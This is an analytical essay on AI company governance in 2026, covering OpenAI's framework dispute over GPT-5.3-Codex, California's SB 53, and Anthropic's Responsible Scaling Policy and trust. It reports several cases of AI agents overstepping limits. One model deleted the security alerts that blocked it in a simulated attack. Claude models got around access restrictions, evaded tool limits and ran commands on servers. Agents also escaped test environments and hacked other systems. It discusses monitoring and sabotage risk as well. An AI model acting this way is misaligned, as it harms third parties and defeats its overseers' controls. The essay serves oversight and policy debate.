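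The embedded assessors may offer another route. OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, the day California sued. Each organization works inside the company within an agreed scope and can publish its findings, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. An assessor who had seen the June alert could have questioned the decision to continue, and would have had no product deadline to meet. But *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the assessors will monitor OpenAI's systems during testing before release. If they can access only models that OpenAI plans to release, they would not have been watching the research prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face.

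## GPT-5.3-Codex and the laws that enforce a company's own framework

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI answered that the requirement did not apply to this model. Such promises had been voluntary until January, when California's SB 53 made them enforceable. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the case might become the law's first test.

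### One row of a table

The dispute is about the row for High cybersecurity capability in the framework's main table. Its columns describe what a model at this level can do, the harm that could follow, and the safeguards OpenAI must have. The last column requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition.

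OpenAI found its condition in the framework's column on harm, which says that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction). The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, says OpenAI had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined High hacking capability with long-range autonomy, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy.

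The Midas Project reads the last column as written, and so does Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. AI Lab Watch had tentatively read the row the same way in April 2025, before anyone had a stake in the answer. The critics' reading fits the text better, because a column headed as safeguards is the natural place to look for conditions on safeguards. OpenAI's reading is still possible, because the harm the company points to is the reason for having these safeguards.

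Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust test for this and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that a company that can't rule out a dangerous capability should assume the model has it. OpenAI had followed this rule for hacking. It rated the model High because the model passed the thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence of High capability.

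The system card contains evidence for both sides. A US government testing center saw the model make progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours of work. In a simulated attack, the model found a key in a log and used it to delete the security alerts that had blocked it. OpenAI wrote that results like these suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it.

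The two readings differ mainly in what OpenAI had to prove. An appendix to the framework lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. If the critics are right, OpenAI could still have used the model widely inside the company, but it first had to make that argument, with evidence, in a Safeguards Report. If OpenAI is right, it did not need a report unless the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI might have struggled to write one, because it concedes in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's work only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on these risks.

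### Who settled the meaning

OpenAI has not said who decided what the row meant. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model did not show long-range autonomy, which is a judgment about the model rather than the text. In doubtful cases, the group is responsible for deciding whether the framework covers a model, but nobody has the job of interpreting the safeguard requirements, so that question falls to management by default. Neither the system card nor the spokesperson's reply mentioned the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

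An interpretation like this can have the same effect as an amendment but receive less scrutiny. If OpenAI had amended the row, SB 53 would have required it to publish the new text with a justification. Instead, it explained the row's intended meaning in a system card note on the day of the release. It promised to make that meaning explicit in later versions of the framework, but had published none by early December.

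SB 53 gives California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a way to challenge such an interpretation in court. In February, Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and ten months later there is no public sign of enforcement over GPT-5.3-Codex. Bonta said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). The state's formal investigation of OpenAI concerned the Hugging Face intrusion, although the office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The lawsuit that followed in November relied on public nuisance and unfair competition law.

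### What SB 53 enforces

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires certain developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, internal use and the governance practices that ensure the company carries out the framework. The law sets no thresholds or safeguards of its own and does not require a board committee. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and a California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency.

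A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to a missing document, an unreported incident or a materially misleading statement about compliance. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The statute has no rule for counting violations when a company uses a model for months without a required safeguard.

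OpenAI's claim that its framework is ambiguous would help it more against a charge of making misleading statements than against a charge of failing to follow the framework. The ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, which could protect what OpenAI wrote in the system card. The requirement to follow the framework has no such exemption. If a court agreed with the Midas Project about the safeguards column, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might reduce the penalty but would not be a complete defense.

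The fines alone are unlikely to change a release decision. Mowshowitz wrote that avoiding a few million dollars in fines would not, by itself, justify delaying GPT-5.3-Codex by even a day. Mowshowitz thinks the law helps mainly because "OpenAI appears to have broken the law" is much easier to communicate than a complaint about a voluntary policy.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow and covers only a loss of control or theft of model weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophe (defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage), and a model deceiving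 its developer to escape controls. The deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior.

Breaking a framework is not on the list of incidents, so a company that knowingly released a model without a required safeguard would violate SB 53 but would not have to report it to the state unless a listed incident followed. The company does send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A missing safeguard might appear in these summaries, but only if the company's own assessment had identified it.

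SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and a broader bill, called settling for SB 53 a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), saying it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). California is still working out how to implement the existing text, which is the subject of *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi and others, 2026).

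### A required route to the directors

SB 53's changes to the state's Labor Code do the most to get reports of breaches to a company's leaders. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company has violated SB 53, which includes breaking its own framework, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and, at least once a quarter, share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

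OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no point at which the board must be told of a suspected violation, so the duty to share employees' reports with the board is a real change. Managers who consider a report unfounded can no longer lawfully keep it from the board. If the employee accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share the report with that person. An employee with evidence that a chief executive violated the framework now has a safer way to reach the other directors than the disappearing email that Ilya Sutskever used in 2023.

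Because sharing is quarterly, however, a report may reach the directors long after the release it was meant to prevent. The law also gives directors no new power to act on the information they receive, and does not require them to respond.

It isn't clear which OpenAI directors should receive the reports. OpenAI says its operating company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with SB 53, but the SSC belongs to the nonprofit. If the reports go to the board of the OpenAI PBC, the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, can see them, because the attorney general conditions entitle him to everything regularly shared with that board. He has no clear right to see reports that stop at the operating company.

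The channel is open only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A member of the Safety Advisory Group's staff would probably be covered, but an engineer who happened to notice a skipped test might not be. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, but they don't get the anonymous channel or the guarantee that directors will hear them.

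Covered employees can also report to the attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. From January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature a yearly summary of the reports received from covered employees, which may give the first indication of whether anyone uses these rights.

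### What the European code asks of a board

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific than SB 53 about who should oversee risk. It asks each signatory to assign oversight of its most serious risks to the supervisory side of its management body, such as a board committee, or to another suitable independent body. It also asks that executives take responsibility for the risks and that other staff monitor them and check that the controls work. METR's (2025) template, based on the code, has separate headings for defining these responsibilities, providing enough resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. The code does not give the overseers a veto over individual releases.

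Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. The act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can follow the code to show that they do. A company that signs the code and then ignores it has not automatically broken the law, but it has to show that it complies in some other way. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that violate the act up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any large developer, that maximum is far higher than California's for a single violation.

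OpenAI assigned the oversight role to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. This formally complies with the code, but a subsidiary's directors are poorly placed to overrule the parent company that makes the models. They might be able to keep a model off the European market, but they have no evident way to stop its training or its release elsewhere.

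### OpenAI's second framework

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designated as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the European code calls for. It also kept the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said the new document meets "baseline legal requirements", while the older one also covers practices that go beyond the law. The Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, so it may define catastrophe differently and does not depend on how much computing power a model took to train. OpenAI's announcement said the new framework applies "relevant parts" of the old one to specific regulatory obligations.

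Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one. The texts differ in both directions:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes harm above 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Kinds of risk | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Adds nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and a broader category of loss of control |
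| Internal use | Covers agents that substantially advance capabilities, even if only staff use them | Covers internal use "in some cases" |
| Most dangerous capability level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No express halt, but no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Hacking capability one level lower | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | No specific safeguards |

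The critics are right about the most important omissions. The new framework describes the top level of hacking capability in almost the same words as the old one, but omits the promise to halt development. It also omits the requirement that the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about, so the Midas Project could not make the same complaint under the new text.

Some of the other criticisms in Not For Private Gain are weaker. It objects that OpenAI now says only that it "may solicit" outside input, but the Preparedness Framework also leaves the choice to the company, since it promises outside testing only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. The new framework names a broader range of risks and covers much smaller disasters, although OpenAI calls its manipulation levels and most of its loss-of-control levels exploratory.

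Neither document does much to ensure that breaches are escalated to the board. Under the new document, OpenAI's incident response plan determines how severe an event is and which "appropriate internal teams" to notify. The SSC sees material changes to the framework, but the text does not require anyone to tell the committee when the company has broken the framework.

### Whether penalties lead companies to promise less

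SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less. It penalizes a developer for breaking its commitments but sets no minimum for what they must contain, so a specific promise carries much more legal risk than a vague one. Mowshowitz complained that the law punished OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. A competitor that had never promised misalignment safeguards could have released the same model without breaking any promise about them.

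OpenAI's new framework fits this prediction, since it came out less than four months after the dispute and left out the disputed requirement. This is suggestive but far from proof. The company also had to prepare for European enforcement starting in August, and it could reasonably want a single document for two laws with different definitions. If it had wanted to escape its promises altogether, it could have cut them from the Preparedness Framework. Its August request for a stronger SB 53 is also evidence that it wasn't simply avoiding liability, although opposing the law a month after the Hugging Face intrusion would have been awkward.

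SB 53 may still apply to a promise that a company moves into a second document. The law defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI has also written that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", which would help the state argue that both are binding. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so even if that argument failed, OpenAI would run a legal risk if it told the public that it followed the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it.

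The answer affects OpenAI staff who want to report a breach. Suppose a safety researcher learns that managers are still developing a model with Critical capability, although nobody has specified the safeguards. That would break the Preparedness Framework, but perhaps not the newer framework. Unless she also believes that the work poses a specific and substantial danger, her right to use the anonymous channel and the company's duty to show her report to the directors both depend on whether the Preparedness Framework still counts under SB 53.

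## How Anthropic reports breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy

An Anthropic employee who suspects a breach of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has a clearer route to the directors than an OpenAI employee with a similar concern. Under the policy, management must tell the board about every report of noncompliance, even if the report turns out to be wrong. Management does not have to tell the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects most of the directors, although the trust gained other powers in 2026. Anthropic has disclosed several departures from the policy or changes to it, but very little about what the board or the trust did in each case.

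### Who hears about a suspected breach

Version 3.4 of the RSP took effect on July 8, 2026, and appears to still be in force. It lets staff report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own names, and gives them a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, a director must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct what it finds, document the result and protect the employee from retaliation.

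According to Anthropic's log of updates, a companion policy posted in March 2026 also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This should help people who are unsure how to read a clause. But an informal question may not count as a report, so the board might never hear of it.

As well as receiving complaints, the Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Anthropic's employees therefore know whom to ask about what the policy means. OpenAI's framework gives nobody the job of interpreting its safeguard requirements, which is partly why the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was hard to settle.

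The Responsible Scaling Officer may have to assess a complaint about a release they approved, using their own reading of the rules. The policy has a special route for complaints about the officer but none for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the final decision on each risk report. An employee could take such a complaint to another executive, but that person may well report to the chief executive too.

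The board must receive quarterly updates on these reports and prompt notice of serious confirmed ones, but the rule requiring this does not mention the LTBT. The trustees must receive regular briefings on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses, so they would probably hear of a serious failure. They might not hear that somebody had skipped a required review unless a director told them. The public is even less certain to hear of a breach, because Anthropic says only that it "may" announce a substantiated one. Breaking the RSP would not necessarily break the law, since Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate document.

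### What has changed since 2023

In the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research center on AI governance, adds that the company also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to update the policy regularly. Later versions added more procedure and removed some of the firmest requirements:

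| Version | Added | Dropped or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (2.0) | Written reports on capabilities and safeguards, outside expert input, more duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer | Board approval of tests in advance, tests every three months |
| February 2026 (3.0) | Regular risk reports, published safety goals, a choice of recipients for breach reports | Promise to pause whatever rivals do |
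| April 2026 (3.1 and 3.2) | LTBT power to request outside review and approve reviewers, regular briefings for the LTBT | Comments on risk reports from "separate" internal reviewers |
| July 2026 (3.4) | Public notice that Anthropic has redacted a report | Unredacted reports for all staff with regular clearance (now at least 200 employees) |

The change in when the board and the trust receive information may matter more than any of these. Under the 2024 version, they received the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before Anthropic went ahead with a release. Now they receive a risk report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each model. If it releases a much more capable model in between, it must publish an analysis of the risks but doesn't have to show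 it to either body first. Neither body could veto a release under the old rule, but both had a chance to object beforehand.

The LTBT's new powers partly make up for this. In February 2026, Anthropic had to consult the trust on the choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports. Since April, it has needed the trust's approval, and the trust can demand a public or private review of all or part of any report. The trustees can also decide that a public report is too heavily redacted for readers to judge the risk. If that report covers a model above Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, the company must then get an outside review. These powers cover the review of a model's risks, and Anthropic can still release the model before the review is finished.

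### Four lapses in the 2024 evaluations

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed small breaches that it had found when reviewing its first year under the policy. Its log lists four. In one, Anthropic ran a round of tests late. In another, its tests left out techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In a third, the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale.

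The remaining lapse bears most directly on the board. Anthropic had replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing whether a model could work autonomously. It considered the new tests stronger, and it may have been right. But it acknowledged that the policy could be read as also requiring an amendment. On that reading, management changed the tests without seeking the approval it presumably needed from the directors.

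Anthropic's account mentions neither the board nor the LTBT. The directors approved the new policy that month, which suggests that they knew of the problems by then, but their approval doesn't show whether anyone had told them when the tests ran late. It is unclear whether today's procedure would keep the board better informed. The procedure requires quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, but Anthropic found these lapses through its own review, and there is no explicit route to the board for a lapse that no employee reports.

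Anthropic dealt with three of the four lapses by changing the policy. It doubled the interval between tests, clarified the rule on amending them, and noted that nobody could yet predict the safety margin with confidence. For the fourth lapse, the missing techniques, it changed its practice by tracking such gaps systematically. The company concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to monitor compliance.

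The first conclusion is reasonable, because a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability that a slower one would find. But under the rewritten policy, most of these lapses would no longer count as breaches. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing them, since no law required it to and outsiders would have struggled to discover them.

### A footnote and the stricter safeguards of May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened the group of insiders that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect against. Eight days later, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Because the wording changed before the safeguards took effect, any shortfall against the old wording would not be a breach.

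In its log, Anthropic calls the change a "minor revision" and doesn't connect it to the launch. The company argued that weapons makers would rather trick a model than steal it. For models able to automate AI research, it also argued that the danger was the AI itself sabotaging work inside the company, so theft by an employee mattered little.

Both arguments concern what the standard should be, and neither explains why it changed when it did. An obvious suspicion is that Anthropic could not meet the old standard by May 22. Or staff preparing for the launch may have read the footnote closely and realized that the company had promised more than it intended. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

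If Anthropic did have a shortfall, it could have used an exception already in the policy. When a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not implement immediately, Anthropic had to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the safeguards were ready. But Anthropic would have had to admit the shortfall to use the exception, whereas after the amendment it no longer had a shortfall to admit.

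The board had to approve the change to the footnote and consult the LTBT about it, and there is no sign that Anthropic skipped either step. But Anthropic has not published what it told the directors and trustees. A change to one footnote would look harmless to them unless someone explained that a launch was eight days away and that the old wording might stand in its way.

The RSP also does not specify whether investigators should apply the rules in force when someone makes a report or those in force when they reach a conclusion. If an engineer had reported on May 13 that a colleague could steal the model, investigators applying the changed rules could find her report unsubstantiated, even though it was correct under the rules in force when she made it.

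### Giving up the unilateral pause

The February 2026 rewrite changed the policy far more than the footnote had, because it withdrew the policy's central promise. Anthropic justified this as a response to a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that paused while others continued would lose its ability to do safety research and leave the least careful companies to set the pace. The company added that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before it had forced the company to pause while rivals continued, and the rewrite did not avert any known breach.

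On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the old threshold at which AI could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. If a model had reached the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how it had dealt with them.

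Version 3 has no threshold for entry-level research. Its lowest threshold for AI research ability is much higher, at the ability to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic kept part of the old requirement, since its risk reports must discuss whether models might sabotage the company's work. But Anthropic could discuss that risk without showing that it has contained it.

Anthropic then adjusted the new threshold twice. In April it said that the pace of AI progress itself had to double, so doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

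On November 10, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and the company's rate of progress, rather than on current models. Zinner points out that the disclosure is consistent with a safety report dated the day before, which concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

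The determination could in principle have triggered the two promises to delay that remain in the rewritten policy, because they cover a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". But the first applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which is hard to claim while OpenAI and Google release models of similar strength. The second applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe. Probably neither condition holds, so Anthropic's policy does not require it to slow down, even though it has reached the threshold for which it recommends the strictest safeguards to the whole industry.

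If Anthropic followed its own rules, the board approved the rewrite after consulting the LTBT. The company has not disclosed what the trustees advised. The trustees gained their powers over outside review two months later. They may have asked for stronger checks, but Anthropic's log gives no reason for the change.

Anthropic calls the policy a "living document" and has clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. Its freedom to pause was never in doubt, and the original promise was valuable because it applied even when the company would rather have continued.

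Some of Anthropic's critics now object to its whole approach. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. In November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

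### Incidents that may not count as breaches

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of unintended behavior by Claude that year. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

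Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported on July 30 and September 9. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

None of this is automatically a breach of the RSP, because the policy governs how Anthropic assesses and reports risks and does not guarantee that a model will never misbehave. If a safeguard fell short in practice of how a risk report described it, Anthropic must track the deviation and report it, generally in the next risk report, which could be months later.

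Anthropic wrote in October that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. The RSP requires prompt notice to the board only for substantiated reports of noncompliance, not for incidents themselves. If a model broke into another organization's system while every employee followed the policy, the directors would have no specific right to be told quickly. Anthropic may have told them anyway, and the LTBT's regular briefings should cover such events eventually. OpenAI's published rules have a similar gap, which the Hugging Face intrusion exposed.

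### What METR can see and whom it tells

Outside evaluators can tell directors and trustees things that management has overlooked or played down. For example, METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports that claim by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from many kinds of misbehavior. METR's best guess was also that the overall risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great damage. It put less weight on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards.

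Agreement of this kind is less reassuring than it sounds, because models are becoming more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

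The RSP does not ensure that an outsider's finding reaches the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a decision. Management must send them its decision, the risk report and the internal feedback on the report. It does not have to send them outside feedback, although the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive whatever outside feedback is available before they approve the report. In a formal outside review, Anthropic can give the reviewer the report up to a week after the board and the trust have it, and the reviewer then has 30 days to comment. Anthropic wants to move toward finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, but has not committed to doing so.

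Directors and trustees could read METR's review because it was public, but it came out about two months after the report. The RSP also calls for a third party to check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. It doesn't require that the board or the trust receive the result, and the check doesn't cover whether the company's decisions were sound.

By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had also greatly expanded METR's access. On October 15, 2026, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario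 Amodei (2026), presents the METR arrangement as a voluntary commitment and argues that the law should require something similar of other developers.

An evaluator who works inside the company could notice a skipped test or a delayed report while there was still time to act. But METR has less power than the bank examiners it is compared to, because their regulator can order a bank to change course and METR can only publish and persuade. No published rule requires METR to brief the board or the trust, or gives it the right to. It's also unclear whether METR's staff could use the RSP's channel for reporting noncompliance, which is for "Anthropic staff". A standing invitation for METR to speak to the trustees without management present would be easy for Anthropic to offer and would make the arrangement far more useful to them.

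### The training delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) harder to steal. It could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Nolan reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

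Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, which was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He did not present it as an RSP requirement. The delay came less than three weeks after the company disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI research, and the two were very probably related. But unless one of the two conditions for a mandatory delay applied, Anthropic was voluntarily doing more than its policy required, so the delay was neither a breach nor an exception.

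There is no public evidence that the board or the LTBT took part in the decision. Nolan and Ortutay both attribute the announcement to Amodei and mention neither body. Both bodies may still have been involved, since directors of a newly listed company would normally expect to discuss a decision of this size, and the trust's briefings must cover model training. Either might have pressed for the delay. Under the RSP, though, management could decide on the delay without asking anyone, and it needs no one's consent to resume in January.

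Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19, and its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the delay was announced. The delay was therefore a poor test of whether Anthropic's safety bodies could hold back a model despite commercial pressure.

The training delay was also short. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The RSP contains no such commitment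 and does not assign the board or the trust to decide when that point has come.

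## What Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can block or undo

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has no general veto over model releases. Its main power is to elect and remove the directors who fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. To stop a release that they thought too dangerous but management supported, the trustees would have to persuade those directors to overrule management, or replace them with directors who would. In October 2026 this power was weaker because one of those four board seats was empty and the chief executive could break a tied vote.

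On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who can say no when the company's mission and profits conflict. The listing made that harder to answer because it gave the co-founders a majority of the ordinary votes and employees their own class of stock.

### A trust without beneficiaries

The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means its trustees serve a stated aim. An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees mismanage it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an explanation by the trust's lawyers, describes the LTBT's aim as much the same as the company's. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.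 They therefore cannot ignore profit, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore it when they decide on safety.

The trust's property is a single share of Class T stock. Anthropic created this class in 2023, at the end of a funding round, and only the trust can hold it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, the stock "generally" lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. It carries no other vote on ordinary stockholder business and no claim on profits. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the stock also has no expiry date.

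Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. In late October 2026, four of the five seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. None of the four is on Anthropic's board, an advantage over OpenAI, where most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board they are supposed to oversee.

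The ban on equity doesn't remove every tie between trustees and the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). He left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). A trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, and one-year terms give trustees little security if they don't. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company while he was a trustee.

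The trustees' expertise is another concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the LTBT looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The current membership supports this view, since none of the four trustees made their name in AI safety research. Trustees with backgrounds in public health or economics can still tell when an executive is dodging a question, but they would find it much harder to reject a technical argument that a model is safe. This makes their power to call for an outside review of a risk report more valuable.

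### From advice to a board vote

In their everyday role, the trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and its effects on society, according to Kahn. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) entitles them to regular briefings. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the listing documents expressly state that the trust and its trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy.

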